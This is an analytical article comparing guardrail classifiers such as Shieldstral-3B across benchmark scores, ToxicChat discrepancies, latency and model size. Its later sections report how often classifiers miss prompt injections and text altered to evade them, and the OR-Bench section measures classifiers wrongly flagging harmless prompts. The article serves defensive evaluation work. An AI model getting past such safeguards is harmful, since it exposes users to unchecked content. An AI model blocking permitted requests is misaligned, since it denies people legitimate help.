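HiveTraceLab's overall score is not an average of F1. For each dataset, it combines the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of harmless items flagged) and the false-negative rate (FNR, the share of harmful items missed):

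g = 2 × (1 − FPR) × (1 − FNR) / ((1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR))

Unlike F1, g doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless items, and a classifier that flags everything gets a g of zero. A dataset with only harmful items contributes its recall instead. The score for a group is the harmonic mean over its datasets, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the 19 group scores. Both kinds of mean give a lot of weight to the worst results, so one bad dataset can lower a model's rank considerably.

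| Classifier | All 19 groups | 16 public groups | Without RTP-LX and OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | **0.764** | **0.747** | 0.832 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.810 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.794 |
| Shieldstral-3B | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.836 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 (15B) | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.726 | 0.699 | **0.849** |

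(The last column, and Qwen3Guard's score on the public groups, follow from the published group scores.)

Shieldstral ranks fourth of 35 both on all the groups and on the public ones alone. It is just behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro on the full set but ahead of it when HiveTraceLab's own tests are excluded. Oblakov and colleagues warn that a gap this small does not establish a stable ranking. Shieldstral also scores higher than Nemotron 3.5 (0.687) and LlamaGuard-4 (0.631), as it does in Mistral's tests.

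### Two groups that decide the order

RTP-LX and OR-Bench are Shieldstral's worst groups, at 0.192 and 0.377. Without them, Qwen3Guard-8B would move from last to first of the six models in the table, and Shieldstral would be second.

The RTP-LX result is weak evidence about Shieldstral in particular. On the Russian responses in that group, the median classifier wrongly flags about 90% of the harmless items, which lowers the whole group's score because that score is a harmonic mean. The data also contains very little harmless text. Only 26 of the 999 items in one English response set are harmless, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of 98.7%. In Mistral's tests on RTP-LX completions, Shieldstral scored 93.5% and the best model 95.9%. If the other languages have a similar mix, every classifier in those tests did worse than one that flagged everything.

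Shieldstral's score of 0.377 on OR-Bench is more worrying for an operator. OR-Bench tests whether classifiers block harmless prompts that look harmful. The score combines two datasets, so Shieldstral must have done very poorly on at least one. If it scored 0.9 or higher on the easier dataset, it scored about 0.24 on the other, getting roughly three quarters of the items wrong. Those items are most likely the harmless prompts of OR-Bench-hard, where the median classifier's false-positive rate is 58%. Qwen3Guard-8B has a similar combined score of 0.341, but YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B reaches 0.870.

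Mistral's own tests would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because Mistral uses XSTest, which also targets excessive caution, to judge responses rather than prompts. Shieldstral scores 0.922 on XSTest in HiveTraceLab's comparison, so it seems to struggle with harder examples.

### Where the scores agree with Mistral's

HiveTraceLab also reports Shieldstral's F1 on two public test sets, to two decimal places. The table covers the four classifiers whose F1 scores on both sets appear in HiveTraceLab's paper and on Mistral's model card.

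| Model | Aegis 2.0 prompts: Mistral / HiveTraceLab | Aegis 2.0 responses: Mistral / HiveTraceLab | ToxicChat: Mistral / HiveTraceLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-3B | 86.2 / 85 | 87.2 / 81 | 84.1 / 61 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 84.6 / 86 | 86.2 / 84 | 75.6 / 58 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 86.3 / 86 | 84.9 / 85 | 72.2 / 49 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 71.5 / 71 | 64.7 / 63 | 51.0 / 26 |

On the Aegis 2.0 prompts, the two groups' scores for each model differ by no more than about a point and a half. This is good evidence that Mistral reported its own model's performance there accurately and didn't put these rivals at a disadvantage.

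On the responses, Shieldstral loses about six points, while the other three lose two or less. HiveTraceLab showed each classifier the response without the user's request, which makes some responses hard to judge. For example, a list of quantities and steps could be a recipe or something dangerous. Mistral trained Shieldstral on requests and responses together, so the missing request may hurt it more than the others. HiveTraceLab tried the normal conversation format on HiveTraceGuard-Pro and found almost no change, but that doesn't show whether Shieldstral's score would change.

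HiveTraceLab also scored 852 replies in this comparison, 39 more than in its internal tests. The extra replies are all harmless, and flagging every one would have lowered Shieldstral's F1 by only about four points. The evidence on responses is therefore weaker than on prompts, and checking Mistral's 87.2% would require a test with the full conversation.

### Why the ToxicChat scores differ so much

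The two groups' results differ widely on only one of these sets, ToxicChat, where Shieldstral drops by 23 points and the other three models in the table drop by 18 to 25.

The results differ partly because Mistral and HiveTraceLab used different sets of messages. Mistral used only the 2,853 human-labelled messages in the test half, as Lin and colleagues do when they evaluate classifiers. HiveTraceLab used all 5,083, including the 2,230 that the automatic filter had set aside as harmless.

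The automatically labelled messages can add false alarms, which lower precision, but they can't change recall. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of the 362 harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would have an F1 of about 83% on the human-labelled part and about 78% on the whole test half.

Shieldstral's loss is too large for this explanation alone. Its F1 of 61% and its group score of 0.732 together determine both error rates. With 362 harmful messages and 4,721 harmless ones, they imply a recall of about 59% and a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. Shieldstral therefore caught about 212 harmful messages, missed 150 and raised around 120 false alarms. (The same calculation for HiveTraceGuard-Pro gives a miss rate of 58%, which is the figure that Oblakov and colleagues report.)

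Now suppose that all the false alarms came from the automatically labelled messages. Removing those messages would raise precision to 100%, and F1 would be

2 × 0.59 / (1 + 0.59) ≈ 0.74

or 74%, still ten points below Mistral's figure. An F1 of 84.1% requires a recall of at least 0.841 / (2 − 0.841) ≈ 73%. Shieldstral must have caught at least 50 more harmful messages in Mistral's test than in HiveTraceLab's.

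The instructions are a likely reason for the difference, since Mistral could describe ToxicChat's standard to Shieldstral, while HiveTraceLab may have used a more general question. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audited disagreements over ToxicChat's labels, found many borderline cases of erotica and harassment, and a classifier that looks for dangerous requests might reasonably pass some of those. *CourtGuard* also notes that merging the separate toxicity and jailbreak labels into one verdict can create disagreements. Merging the labels probably matters less here, because about 361 messages in the test half would be toxic at the collection's overall rate of 7.1%, and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which tests a classifier for Taiwanese Mandarin, counts 362 with either label.

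All the classifiers in the table lost a lot of points, including those with fixed taxonomies, so something in HiveTraceLab's setup that affected all of them probably also contributed. Nobody outside the company can identify it without the code.

Shieldstral still has the highest ToxicChat score of the fifteen models that HiveTraceLab compared in detail. Its lead over Qwen3Guard-8B is three points, down from 8.5 in Mistral's test, and its lead over Nemotron 3.5 is 12 points in both tests. The lead over Nemotron is more reliable than the absolute score of 84.1%, because all absolute scores change with the test setup.

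### An earlier comparison of the rivals

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from June 2026, covers most of Shieldstral's text rivals, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. Shieldstral came out two months later and is not included. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia, which makes several of the classifiers tested, but says it did the analysis independently. It concludes that no single classifier is best for every use.

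Of the test's 7,232 prompts, 5,083 (about 70%) came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Only the WildGuardTest part resembles Mistral's setup. Artificial Analysis used the larger version of ToxicChat, as HiveTraceLab did, and it scored XSTest's prompts, whereas Mistral scored responses to them. The same models can therefore rank differently in its averages and Mistral's, even if neither group made a mistake.

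The main advantage of this comparison is that Artificial Analysis published every instruction it used. For classifiers that need a policy, it wrote one broad policy per model type and used it on all three test sets. This fairly tests how the models work without tuning, but the wording of the policies creates problems. The policy for GPT-OSS-Safeguard gives a romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content, so a model that follows it faithfully may lose points on ToxicChat's borderline sexual messages. The guideline for ShieldGemma-9B doesn't mention sexual content.

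Mistral's results for these two models also depend on the wording of a policy, which readers can't inspect.

### Measured speed

HiveTraceLab sent each classifier one request at a time and measured how long the verdict took to arrive. The table gives the median times.

| Model | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 14.3 |
| Shieldstral-3B | 14.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 37.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 54.9 |
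| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 96.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 152.7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 243.3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 359.9 |

Shieldstral is nearly four times as fast as Nemotron 3.5 and ten times as fast as Qwen3Guard-8B. It is also more than twice as fast as Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. Qwen3Guard writes out a label and a category, while Shieldstral outputs a single token. These speed results are the clearest outside support for Mistral's claim that the single-token answer makes the model efficient.

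The times depend heavily on the server setup. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14.3 ms in the comparison and 32.8 ms when the company ran the same weights under a different configuration. ShieldGemma-9B is slower than models of similar size that write longer answers, which probably reflects how HiveTraceLab ran it. The ratios between models are more informative than the absolute times, but they could also change on other hardware. The test doesn't simulate a busy service handling many requests at once.

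Shieldstral needs a separate call for each policy, and ten calls in a row would take about 147 ms, roughly as long as one verdict from Qwen3Guard-8B.

How much a delay matters depends on whether the classifier is checking the user's message or the model's reply. Artificial Analysis points out that a check on the message can often run alongside the main model, so the user may not notice the delay. A check on the reply may force the service to hold back text it has already generated.

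### Does a larger classifier do better?

Mistral presents its tie with a 20-billion-parameter model as evidence that good data can make up for size. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *GUARDSET-X*, which tested 19 classifiers and found that smaller ones don't always do worse than larger ones from the same family. To build the test, they collected more than 150 real safety policies from areas such as finance, law and social media, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write more than 100,000 examples that break or follow them.

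In two pairs of classifiers, the smaller version had the higher average F1. LlamaGuard 3 scored 48.5% with 1 billion parameters and 42.3% with 8 billion. Granite Guardian, a family of classifiers from IBM, scored 77.4% with 3 billion parameters and 74.9% with 5 billion.

The LlamaGuard pair is poor evidence. Half the examples in the test are unsafe, and the smaller model's F1 and recall imply a precision between 48% and 51% in every area, about what random flagging would achieve. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7%, far above both models. The smaller model scored higher because it flagged more content, not because it could tell safe from unsafe. Kang and colleagues also left out ShieldGemma because its scores were so low, but in their results the 9-billion-parameter version beats the 2-billion-parameter one in every area. That leaves only Granite Guardian, whose two versions are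 close in size.

HiveTraceLab's overall scores allow a comparison of more families.

| Family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B: 0.712 | 8B: 0.726 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6B: 0.720 | 8B: 0.764 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B: 0.629 | 8B: 0.663 |
| SingGuard | 2B: 0.755 | 4B: 0.634 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B: 0.525 | 9B: 0.491 |

The larger version performs better than the smaller one in three model families and worse in two. Size evidently helps less than one might expect, and it is not unusual for a 3-billion-parameter model to keep up with models several times larger. The comparison doesn't show that Mistral's data is the reason Shieldstral keeps up, since versions within a family can also differ in training and settings.

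Qwen3Guard is the most useful family here because it comes in three sizes. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises F1 by one point on the Aegis 2.0 prompts, two on the responses and three on ToxicChat. The 4-billion-parameter model is within a point of the largest on all three. On HiveTraceLab's unaltered Russian requests, though, F1 is 63% for the smallest model, 76% for the middle one and 80% for the largest. Model size may matter more outside English, which would fit Shieldstral's weaker results in several other languages.

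### Russian and altered text

Shieldstral supports 12 languages, including Russian. On HiveTraceLab's Russian tests, it ranks in the middle of the fifteen models, well below its rank on ToxicChat.

| Russian test | F1 (%) | Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, unaltered | 72 | 4 | 13 |
| Requests, altered to obscure the text | 82 | 8 | 24 |
| Replies | 71 | 1 | 34 |

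Shieldstral's F1 is ten points higher on the altered requests than on the unaltered ones, although both error rates are nearly twice as high. F1 is higher because about 43% of the altered requests are harmful, compared with 7.5% of the unaltered ones. In the unaltered set, even a false-positive rate of 4% means that more than a third of the flagged requests are harmless.

The figure for replies is based on only 61 harmful items. Shieldstral missed about 21 of them, and again the classifiers didn't see the user's request. HiveTraceGuard-Pro leads on the unaltered requests with 88%, but its developer wrote these tests and used them during development. SingGuard-2B scores 87% without that advantage, so unfamiliarity with the test doesn't fully explain Shieldstral's 72%.

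Shieldstral ranks tenth of the fifteen models on prompt injection, attempts to override an AI system's instructions. It caught 74% of the 4,417 English examples and 84% of the same examples in Russian, so a general weakness in Russian can't explain these results. On S-Eval, another public test, it caught 73% of plain harmful requests and 61% of versions built to get past safety measures. The best model caught 95% of those versions. None of these sets contains harmless items, so a model that flags too much has an advantage.

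These results fit the limitations in the model card, where Mistral warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on obfuscated text and on languages with less training data. Other classifiers share the problem to very different degrees. Kang and colleagues altered unsafe examples to evade detection, using only examples that five of the strongest models in their study had all caught. WildGuard missed about 20% of the altered examples, and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 93%. Nobody has published the same test for Shieldstral.
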